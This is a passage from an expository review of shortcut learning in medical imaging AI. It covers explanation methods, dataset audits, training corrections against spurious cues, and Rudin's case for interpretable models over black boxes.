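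The heat maps also raised false alarms. The normal network did not use the tag, but when it received an image with the tag, its map still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for the spurious network. In experiments with watermarks and image lightness, *Feature salience* (2026) similarly finds that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out, not on how informative it is for the task. A bright spot on a token is therefore a reason to investigate, but doesn't prove that the token affected the diagnosis.

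Adebayo and colleagues then considered a developer who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. They compared the heat maps of spurious and normal networks on such images. For three methods the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their standard, so the maps did differ. But most developers don't have a normal network for comparison, and a difference on untagged images doesn't show that a tag is the cause. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may help to detect unknown cues, and proposes a measure for comparing different families of explanation on this task.

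Adebayo and colleagues also tested what people can do with an explanation, which matters more than its similarity score. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier. Some received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, with warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, with warning |
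|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people given both a warning and the concept scores tended to reject the spurious network. Heat maps were of some use, since people without a warning gave the spurious network a median of 3 and the normal one a median of 4. But 3 is neutral, and a hospital would want a clear rejection. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better than these participants did with pictures of dogs, particularly if they recognised the cue as irrelevant.

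Developers also have to choose suitable images. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a visible cue to draw heat maps for images that contain it and for the class it is linked to. A small random sample may include no such images. If a cue appears in 5% of a collection, there is a 36% chance that 20 random images will all lack it (0.95²⁰ = 0.36).

### Changing an image until the diagnosis flips

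A *counterfactual image* shows how an image would have to differ for the classifier to give another answer. A generative network alters the original until the classifier's score crosses a threshold, for example between benign and malignant. Because the result is a complete image, it can show changes in colour or texture that a heat map can't.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used counterfactual images to audit five skin cancer classifiers. Two were consumer smartphone apps, and the others came from or imitated academic and competition models. For each classifier, the team trained one image generator on dermoscopic images, which are taken through a magnifying instrument, and another on ordinary clinical photographs.

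The team trained each generator to produce realistic images that stayed close to the original but changed the classifier's answer. Unlike the generators in DeGrave's COVID-19 study, these learned from the classifier's output, and the team added a restriction to discourage changes that didn't affect that output.

The generators made a benign and a malignant version of each image. The team compared the two versions with each other instead of with the original, so that they would not mistake a change the generator made to every image for a cue. Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of pairs in a blinded test. For each pair, they chose the version that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences they saw.

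The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also associate with melanoma. Some classifiers also responded to other recognised signs, such as an irregular network of pigment. But hair, skin grooves and the pinkness of the surrounding skin also influenced predictions, and their effects varied between classifiers. The team found no dermatological literature that treats these background features as common signs of melanoma.

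Pinkness was the easiest of these to test directly. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 images in the dermoscopic collection and recorded how the scores changed. Pinker images got lower malignancy scores from one classifier, DeepDerm, and higher scores from another, Scanoma, as the counterfactual images had suggested. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. Lighting or camera settings could therefore change a diagnosis when a score is close to the threshold.

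The other cues have less support, because no reliable method existed for adding or removing a feature such as an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. The number of pairs in which a feature differed is also only a rough guide to its importance, because it depends on what the generator can easily change and what the dermatologists notice. The dermatologists could miss a subtle cue that has a large effect.

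The method also doesn't determine which cues are shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues point out that hair may indicate where on the body a mole is, and that brown spots on the surrounding skin may reflect sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma. Agreement with dermatologists isn't a good test of accuracy either. Of the classifiers, Scanoma most often matched their judgments about which version looked malignant, but some others were better at identifying melanoma.

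More recent generators produce very realistic images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish its counterfactual retinal images from real ones. Realism makes the images easier to interpret, but doesn't show that the classifier used every feature that changed. The paper also suggests showing patients with diabetes how their eyes might look with good or poor blood sugar control. This use would require a separate test, because a counterfactual image shows what would change a classifier's answer, which may not be how the disease develops. *RoentMod* notes that earlier text-guided generators for chest X-rays sometimes added features that nobody had requested.

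### Combining explanations with experiments

The best argument for post hoc explanations is that they have helped to find real shortcuts. In the COVID-19 study, they highlighted the markers on the X-rays, and the researchers then swapped the markers to test their effect. Adebayo's participants could look at explanations but couldn't run such experiments. They also didn't have results from external tests, which the COVID-19 researchers had already used to learn that there was something to look for.

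Some newer methods are designed to use heat maps to find problems that no one has noticed yet. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heat maps from many images with outlines of the objects in them. This can reveal a cue that appears in different positions, which would be blurred out by simply averaging the maps. The method found a shortcut that hardly affected accuracy, so ordinary tests might have missed it. Experts should also need to review fewer maps one at a time, but the method is less likely to help with a cue that has no outline, such as a tint.

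For cues that people can't see, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes comparing heat maps from different networks. In earlier work, the same team compared maps from networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans with maps from networks that predict sex and race, and concluded from the overlap that the disease networks used these traits as shortcuts. Nobody has to recognise the cue in the image, but someone must still decide which traits to test. Overlap is also weaker evidence than a change in the diagnosis, because two networks might use the same brain region for different reasons. For example, a region could differ between men and women and also shrink in Alzheimer's disease.

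Heat maps are most likely to expose a shortcut when the cue is visible, occupies a distinct area of the image, and appears in the images a developer examines. The developer must also recognise that the classifier shouldn't rely on it. Counterfactual images can also reveal shortcuts based on colour and texture, provided the generator can reproduce the cue and an expert can identify it. With either method, editing the suspected cue and measuring the change in the classifier's score provides much stronger evidence than the picture alone.

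A normal-looking heat map is much less informative, because a network that relies on a drain beside the lung or a tint across the whole image can also produce one. Experts may be unable to recognise the traces a scanner leaves in its images, whatever picture they are shown. Researchers can still detect the influence of these traces by varying the link between scanner and disease in the test images, as Bender and colleagues did.

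## Auditing data and models for shortcuts, and training against them

Bender and colleagues could vary the link between device and disease because they knew which device had taken each image. Hospitals record a lot of this kind of information, so developers can look for likely shortcuts before they train a network. Other checks test a trained network, and several training methods are designed to stop a network from learning a known cue. None of these approaches requires anyone to follow the network's computation.

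### Screening a dataset before training

An attribute such as the scanner model can become a shortcut only if it helps predict the label and can be detected in the image. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT, an audit based on these two conditions. The team came from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices.

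For the first condition, they calculate an attribute's *utility*, which is the mutual information between the attribute *A* and the label *Y*:

utility = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*).

H(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, which is 1 bit if half the images show the disease. H(*Y* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. With that even split, a metal token that appears in 90% of diseased images and 10% of healthy ones would have a utility of 0.53. G-AUDIT also corrects for the number of values an attribute can take, because an attribute with many values can match the labels by chance.

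For the second condition, *detectability*, they train a network to predict the attribute from the image and calculate the mutual information between its predictions and the true values. If the disease affects how the image looks, they train separate networks on diseased and healthy images. A single network trained on both could predict that a patient is old by detecting a disease common in old people, so age would seem detectable even if age itself did not affect the image.

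Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with each lesion classed as malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

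Image size has no medical connection to cancer, but it depends on the camera, and clinics differ in both their cameras and their patients. The networks could predict an image's original size even after the team resized all the images to the same dimensions.

Even a utility of 0.05 can reflect a substantial imbalance. If malignant and benign images were equally common, a yes-or-no cue with this utility could appear in 63% of the malignant images and 37% of the benign ones. To estimate the possible harm, the team planted an artificial mark with a chosen utility and tested networks on images where the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of year or image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the link between a cue and the diagnosis is unlikely to reverse completely at a real hospital.

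A high score doesn't prove that an attribute is a bad cue. Age, for example, can predict malignancy because skin cancer is more common in older people. A score of zero can also be misleading. Skin colour did not predict malignancy in this collection, but a network could still do worse on dark skin if few training images showed it.

Drenkow and colleagues claim that their audit would have found the chest drains in pneumothorax images automatically, but it could have done so only if someone had already recorded which images contained a drain. Similarly, the skin audit could not flag the rulers that dermatologists often place next to moles in photographs, because rulers were not among its attributes. If a cue is recorded, however, the audit can find it even when it is hard to see. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, reports that this version reliably identified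 nearly imperceptible artefacts.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that respond to one image property, such as sharpness, and checks whether they can separate positive from negative images. This audit doesn't need recorded attributes. If it finds no shortcut, that result applies only to the properties for which someone has built such a network.

### Masking the organ that shows the disease

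*The medical algorithmic audit* (2022) recommends that developers and hospitals share the work of testing finished models by studying errors, comparing subgroups and trying to provoke failures. One way to provoke a failure is to hide the organ a doctor would examine. If the network still detects the disease, it must be using something else in the image.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, tested the effect of masking parts of the image, using 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. A network trained on complete X-rays detected pleural effusion with an AUC of 0.86 when they blacked out the lungs. When they kept only the lungs, cut out along their outline, its AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing. When they kept the whole rectangle around the lungs, its AUC was 0.91.

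These results don't show that the network ignored the fluid. An effusion lies around the lung, so an outline drawn close to the lung may exclude some of it, and the shape of the outline may also reveal the disease. The network may also have done poorly on the cut-out lungs because it wasn't trained on such images.

Sourget and colleagues used a stricter test that avoids most of these problems. They trained and tested networks on X-rays with the entire rectangle around the lungs blacked out, which also hides the lungs' shape. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. By contrast, a radiology resident who looked at 35 cases of disease with the lungs or the rectangle removed identified only two, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible. The edges of these X-rays evidently contain information about the label that doctors don't use. But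 a network trained on complete images may not rely on it, because it has better evidence.

Masking can't reveal a shortcut that lies in the same place as the disease. Sourget and colleagues trained a second group of networks to detect glaucoma in 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma mainly from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The networks seemed to rely on the disc too, since the AUC was 0.78 for the disc alone and 0.58 or lower with the disc hidden. But when the team enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one of the two groups, healthy or glaucoma, the AUC rose to 1.0. The networks were apparently responding to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself.

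### Varying how strongly a network encodes a trait

Masking also can't test for a trait such as age, which shows in the bones, the heart and the lungs. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) proposed a different test in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They added a second output to a network, so that the same internal features had to predict both the disease and the trait. In simplified form, the training loss is

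loss = *L*(disease) + *μ* × *L*(trait).

Training pushes the features to carry more information about the trait if *μ* is positive and less if it is negative. Developers can train several networks with different values of *μ* and compare the gap in performance between, for example, older and younger patients. If the gap grows as the features encode age more strongly, the network is probably using age as a shortcut.

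Brown and colleagues applied the test to chest X-rays and skin images and found that shortcuts did not explain every gap. For example, younger patients might have milder disease that is harder to see, in which case removing information about age would not help them.

### Reweighting the training images

The simplest correction is to remove the link between the cue and the disease from the training data. Developers group the images by diagnosis and cue, then give the rare combinations more weight in the loss or show them to the network more often.

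In the metal token example, 100 training images would include 45 diseased with the token, 5 diseased without it, 5 healthy with it and 45 healthy without it. To make the four groups count equally, each image in the small groups needs a weight of 25/5 = 5, and each image in the large ones 25/45 = 0.56. After this weighting, the token is unrelated to disease, so the best rule uses only the real sign of disease. That rule is 75% accurate at every hospital, including the original one, where the shortcut was 90% accurate. A developer who relies on an ordinary internal test will therefore think the correction made the network worse.

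Reweighting needs enough images in the rare groups. If only five patients have the disease without the token, a network may memorise their images. Reweighting also becomes harder with several cues, because each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups.

### Marking where the disease is

Another approach is to train the network on where each finding appears in the image. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, collected 34,501 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around nine kinds of finding. They trained one network, CheXNet, only on whether each finding was present, and another, CheXDet, to draw the boxes as well. They scored each image by the highest confidence CheXDet assigned to any box.

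The two networks did equally well on the internal test when trained on at least 40% of the training images. The table shows AUCs on images from other hospitals.

| Finding and test collection | CheXNet | CheXNet with 179,919 extra images | CheXDet with 20% of the images | CheXDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture, NIH | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Fracture, PadChest | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
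| Nodule, PadChest | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Pneumonia, PadChest | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pleural effusion, PadChest | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

CheXNet detected fractures with an AUC of 0.93 on the internal test but lost nearly all of that ability on outside images. Adding many more training images without bounding boxes did not solve the problem. The boxes helped most with small findings that can appear in different places, and made little difference for effusion or an enlarged heart.

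The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes, because CheXDet also had a different design and used larger images (768 × 768 pixels instead of 512 × 512). The boxes still probably account for much of the gain, because larger images, which make small fractures easier to see, should also have helped on the internal test, where the networks were about equal.

Luo and colleagues think CheXDet still used shortcuts to some extent, because its performance also fell on outside images. A box around a collapsed lung may well include the drain. The boxes also took a lot of expert time, since two radiologists read each image and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

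A related approach uses outlines only during an early stage of training. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, trained networks to outline lesions while learning to classify them, and compared this with training them to match images to short medical texts. They report that both methods shifted the networks' attention towards the lesions and that the texts worked better. They credit the texts' advantage to the diagnostic detail in medical language, but they wrote each text from the image's label, so the text added no information about the patient beyond that label. The advantage may instead come from what the text model had already learned about medical terms.

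### Separating disease features from confounder features

If developers know the confounder, they can also try to keep information about it out of the features that produce the diagnosis. The network splits its features into two parts, *z*₁ for the disease and *z*₂ for the confounder, and training penalises any information the two parts share:

loss = ½ [*L*(disease) + *L*(confounder)] + *λ* × I(*z*₁; *z*₂).

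I(*z*₁; *z*₂) is their mutual information, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Written out, it is the average of

ln [*p*(*z*₁, *z*₂) / (*p*(*z*₁) *p*(*z*₂))]

over all images, which is zero only if knowing one part tells you nothing about the other.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a neural network, so a second network *T* estimates it. *T* receives some pairs of *z*₁ and *z*₂ from the same image and some from different images, and learns to give the matching pairs higher scores. The estimate is

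mean of *T* over matching pairs − ln(mean of e^*T* over mismatched pairs).

Training alternates between improving this estimate and changing the main network's features to lower it. The method is called mutual information neural estimation (MINE).

Müller and Berens benchmarked MINE against several alternatives on their X-rays with a 95% link between effusion and sex, and on retinal scans in which they had linked drusen, small deposits under the retina, to an artificial image filter. The second and fourth columns below give AUCs on test images with the link reversed. The third shows how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the disease features, where 50% is ideal.

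| Method | Effusion, link reversed | Sex identified from disease features | Drusen, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 69% | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 76% | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 54% | 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 |
| MINE and rebalancing | 0.84 | 50% | 0.97 |
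| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 | 82% | 0.82 |

Adversarial training here means penalising the network when its features predict the confounder, as a negative *μ* does in the test by Brown and colleagues. Distance correlation is another measure of how strongly the features and the confounder depend on each other.

For effusion, MINE was barely better than rebalancing, which is much simpler. MINE removed more of the information about sex, but that did little to improve the diagnosis. The separation methods had a clearer advantage on the retinal scans, although the results for rebalancing varied considerably between training runs (a standard deviation of 0.09).

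The distance correlation penalty failed on the X-rays without rebalancing, probably because it conflicted with the data. If effusion and sex are paired the same way in 95% of the training images, features that correctly predict effusion can't be independent of features that correctly predict sex. Rebalancing removes this conflict. MINE worked without rebalancing, though it is unclear why.

Maximum mean discrepancy has a more basic flaw, which is that it measures whether *z*₁ and *z*₂ have similar distributions, not whether they are independent. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ were identical, the penalty would be zero, even though each would fully determine the other.

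Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, extended the mutual information penalty to several confounders at once. They trained models to predict whether a brain scan came from a younger or an older person, on images in which age was linked to both sex and the study that supplied the scan. On test images with these links reversed, their method was 82.8% accurate, compared with 81.9% for rebalancing and 27.2% for ordinary training. On test images without the links, rebalancing was 87.3% accurate and their method 82.6%.

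Fay and colleagues point out that rebalancing more than tripled the number of training images the network had to process. But their own method was sensitive to its settings. Without two mechanisms to balance the parts of the loss, its accuracy was only 46.3%, even on images with the same links as the training data.

All these experiments used very strong links between the shortcut and the label. When Müller and Berens varied this link on handwritten digits, the correction methods did not help substantially until the link exceeded about 85%. A hospital with a weaker link may therefore gain little from a complicated method.

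### Whether a correction holds at other hospitals

Reversing a link on purpose doesn't reproduce everything that changes at a new hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied real changes of site. They trained networks on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, measured how strongly each network encoded patients' demographic traits, and compared its error rates between groups. Their data included six collections of chest X-rays from different countries, so they could test the same networks on images from other sites.

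Networks that encoded a trait more strongly tended to have larger gaps in their error rates. Kim and colleagues found that removing sex hardly affected diagnoses, but they compared AUCs, not error rates, so the two findings don't conflict. A correlation across networks doesn't prove that the encoding caused the gaps, which is why it is useful that Brown and colleagues manipulated the encoding directly.

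Yang and colleagues then applied corrections such as rebalancing and adversarial training, which reduced the gaps on data similar to the training data, often with little loss of accuracy. But the networks that were fairest at the original site were often not the fairest at a new one. One likely reason is that a gap can have different causes at different hospitals. For example, a correction that offsets the effect of age at one hospital will not correct labels that are less reliable for older patients at another.

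The networks that encoded the least demographic information were more often fair at new sites. A developer without data from the new hospital could therefore choose, from equally accurate networks, the one that encodes the least. This is only a tendency, so the hospital still needs to compare error rates between groups of its own patients.

### Cues that nobody has labeled

G-AUDIT, reweighting and feature separation all require someone to name the confounder and record it for every image. Fay and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their method. Masking and lesion boxes avoid this requirement, but they need experts to mark where the disease is. Jabbour and colleagues' transfer method also avoids it, but only works where a suitable second disease exists.

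*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labeling to a few images, with an expert picking some that contain the cue and some that don't. A pretrained encoder turns these images into embeddings, and the method averages the embeddings in each group. Every other image receives the label of the group whose average is more similar to its own embedding. A small network then learns to produce similar features for images of the same patient with the same diagnosis, whether or not the cue is present.

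The experiment used pneumothorax in CheXpert, with medical devices such as drains as the cue. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups formed by diagnosis and device was 35.6% for a simple classifier without correction and 73.0% for SpurCon. But reweighting the same classifier with the guessed labels already gave 71.0%, so most of the gain came from having approximate labels, not from the new training method.

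Just Train Twice, an older method, doesn't require anyone to name the cue during training. It trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong, assuming that many of them contradict the shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy on CheXpert was 57.3%, better than no correction but well below reweighting with guessed labels. The comparison somewhat favours SpurCon, which used an encoder trained on medical images, while Just Train Twice started from a network trained on everyday photographs.

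The results on skin images, with rulers as the cue, are harder to interpret. Without correction, the simple classifier was 98.2% accurate on average but got every image in its worst group wrong. Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy to 58.6% and lowered the average to 74.8%. Malignant lesions are rare in this collection, so the classifier may have failed because it called almost everything benign, with or without a ruler. Reweighting also corrects for that imbalance, and the AUC fell from 0.863 to 0.835. The higher worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the classifier had relied on rulers.

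## Rudin's argument for replacing black boxes with interpretable models

The audits and training methods above leave the network a black box, and most of them work only for cues that someone has already thought of. Rudin (2018) proposed a more basic response in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can follow from the start instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the article in 2019.

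Rudin gives five reasons for replacing black boxes with interpretable models. They concern accuracy, the faithfulness of explanations, the detail explanations leave out, the use of outside knowledge, and human error. Most of her examples come from criminal justice and lending, where the input is a table of facts about a person, so each reason needs to be checked separately for X-rays.

### The dispute over accuracy

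Rudin argues that complicated models are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, though many researchers assume they are. If those researchers were right, a hospital that wanted to understand its model would have to accept more errors. When the data are tables with meaningful columns, such as age or the number of past arrests, simple models often predict about as well as neural networks. Rudin saw this when predicting failures in New York City's power grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them significantly improved the predictions.

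The dispute goes back at least to 2001, when the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman called this an exception. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sides with Hoadley. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict because the simple models he had in mind, linear formulas and decision trees built with CART, were too weak. CART, a method from 1984, chooses its splits by rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree overall. Computers can now run that search in seconds or minutes.

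*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the point with data that FICO released for a 2018 competition to predict who would default on a loan. The last three columns of the table show how much a model relies on one variable, measured by how much the model's loss rises when that variable's values are scrambled.

| Model | AUC | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit in use |
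|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.789 | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.799 | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 0.806 | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The additive model is interpretable and has the highest AUC, although the differences are no larger than the variation between test runs. An eight-layer neural network reached an AUC of 0.792. FICO had asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but an interpretable model won one of the prizes.

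The table also shows that equally accurate models can rely on quite different variables. If the share of credit in use were a shortcut, nobody could tell from the AUC that logistic regression depended on it and the additive model did not.

Rudin is more cautious about images. In her original article she accepted that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She claimed only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. Her example was a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored *prototypes*, which are patches of its training images.

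### Why she distrusts explanations

An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and users can't tell which ones. Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time too unreliable for people to trust either one.

Even close agreement between two models can mislead, because they can reach the same answers from different facts. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the chance that a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race, and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The same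 could happen with X-rays. If one ward uses only portable scanners and no other ward has them, a rule based on the ward and a rule based on the scanner will agree on every image, whichever the network uses.

This argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. A heat map isn't meant to reproduce a network's output, and it can be useful without being complete. For example, heat maps helped DeGrave and colleagues find the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. Rudin's argument is a good reason not to treat an explanation as a full account of the model, but it doesn't rule out using explanations to find shortcuts.

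Rudin also objects that many explanations leave out how a model uses the information it relies on. She shows two essentially identical heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". Researchers often print only the map for the correct label, so readers don't see this similarity. She adds that such maps tend to highlight edges. The randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues support this for Guided Backprop but not for Grad-CAM.

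### Outside knowledge and human error

People who use a score often have information that the model doesn't use. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, so a judge has to allow for it separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the formula were published, they could see that the seriousness of the charge was missing. When a score already includes something doctors know, they may count it twice, as in the hip fracture simulation.

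Complicated procedures also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each person. If 1% of entries contain a typing error, 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) have at least one error, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. An image classifier has no questionnaire, so this reason applies less directly to radiology, although an archive that stores some X-rays with inverted colours causes a similar problem. Rudin's related point about maintenance applies to radiology too, because a hospital that adds an explanation model to a black box has two models to check instead of one.

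### COMPAS and a three-rule model

Rudin compares COMPAS with a model produced by an algorithm called CORELS. The whole model fits in four lines:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
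- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of people misclassified + *λ* × number of rules.

With *λ* = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but mathematical results let CORELS discard large groups of lists without examining them. It found the best list for data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute.

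On those data, the two models had similar accuracy and similar rates of both kinds of error, so the courts gained no apparent accuracy from the secrecy or the extra questions. The short list has faults, such as treating young men more harshly than young women with the same record, but anyone who reads it can see them and object.

The comparison provides little evidence about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without machine learning, and Rudin believes it would be interpretable if its owner published it. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, whereas a chest X-ray network would remain one even if its developers published every weight.

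### Asthma and pneumonia

A medical example is closer to the shortcuts found in X-rays. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) predicted which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, which could help hospitals decide whom to treat at home. In their data, patients with asthma died less often than other patients because doctors knew they were at high risk and gave them intensive care. A model trained on this data could rate patients with asthma as low risk, and a hospital that relied on it could send them home without the care they needed.

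An earlier project had found the same pattern in a model made of rules. Its neural networks were more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients, because the networks might have learned other false lessons that nobody could see. Caruana and colleagues instead used an additive model, which in simplified form is

risk score = *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + …

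Each function can be drawn as a graph, so doctors could see that asthma lowered the score, and could correct that term without retraining the rest.

The false lesson arose because treatment had changed the data, as it had with the chest drains in images of collapsed lungs. An internal test would not have revealed it, because asthma predicted survival in the held-back patients too. An external test might also have missed it, because other hospitals probably treat asthma patients the same way. This kind of case supports Rudin's position most strongly, because reading the model exposed an error that would have raised its measured accuracy.

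The discovery also depended on asthma having its own labeled column in the data, and on doctors knowing enough to recognise that its effect was wrong. These conditions may not hold for X-rays, where a pattern of sensor noise has no label and few radiologists would know how to interpret it.

### Commercial incentives and two policy proposals

Rudin argues that simple models are often as good as complicated ones, but hospitals and courts still buy complicated ones because companies profit from secrecy. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could apply three published rules themselves. The company is also unaffected by most errors. For example, a mistake in a score may keep someone in prison for extra years without harming the firm that designed it.

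Rudin also cites BreezoMeter, a company whose air quality model Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. The model rated the air as good when other models showed it was dangerous and people reported ash on their cars. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't find out why it failed.

One argument for keeping a model secret is that people would manipulate a published score. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that people who try to raise their credit score become better borrowers. She is more sympathetic to the objection that interpretable models take more computing and expert time, and that many organisations have no one trained to build them. For high-stakes decisions, she thinks the extra effort is justified because using a flawed model would be worse.

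She puts forward two possible rules:

1. For certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may use a black box if an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists.
2. Any organisation that introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Under the stricter rule, developers could be paid once for an interpretable model and then release it to the public. Rudin acknowledges that applying this rule too broadly could discourage companies from working on useful products. The reporting rule would let a buyer judge whether a black box's extra accuracy is worth having.

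Neither proposal specifies the test on which models should be compared, and when a model can use a shortcut, the choice of test can determine which model wins. On the internal test in the metal token example, a black box that uses the token would beat an interpretable model that uses only the real sign of disease. The stricter proposal would permit the black box, and a report under the other would present the gain from the shortcut as better accuracy. Both proposals would therefore need external tests, but a cue that works everywhere, such as a chest drain, could distort those too.

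Under the reporting rule, companies would also build competitors to their own products. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to make them do this carefully, which seems optimistic for a small market with few outside experts. Still, even a crude baseline can be informative. The Warwick team's cancer networks looked much less impressive when compared with predictions made from the tumour's grade alone.

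By 2024, Rudin's position included explicit exceptions. Rudin and colleagues recommend interpretable models as the default for many high-stakes decisions, but would allow a black box when it is 100% accurate, when nobody needs a reason for its output, or when there is no practical way to build an interpretable model. Their examples for the first two exceptions are finding lesions in medical images and outlining structures in them.

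These exceptions could cover much of radiology. Exempting models with perfect accuracy is also risky if that accuracy was measured on an internal test, since the COVID-19 networks scored almost perfectly on internal tests.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin supports her claim about accuracy with examples and a theoretical argument. The argument begins with Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

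The *Rashomon set* contains all the models in a given class whose loss is within a small margin of the best. If *F* is the class, *L*(*f*) is the average loss of model *f* on the training data, *f*\* is the model with the lowest loss and *θ* is the margin, then

Rashomon set = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *θ* }.

For example, if the best decision tree misclassifies 10% of patients and *θ* is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 11%. The *Rashomon ratio* is the size of this set divided by the size of the whole class.

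Rudin's informal argument is that a large and varied set of accurate models probably includes one that people can understand. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this into a theorem. Its proof has four steps:

1. Take a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it, such as deep and shallow decision trees.
2. Assume that every accurate complex model has a simple model within distance *δ* of it, which means that their predictions are nearly the same.
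3. Suppose the Rashomon set is large enough to hold several separate balls of models, each with radius *δ*.
4. Each ball must then contain at least one simple model, and that model is accurate because the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set.

The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as separate balls that fit in it. The theorem also requires a loss that changes smoothly as the predictions change. The argument depends heavily on the second step's assumption that simple models can imitate the complex ones. If they can't, they may all lie outside the Rashomon set, however large it is.

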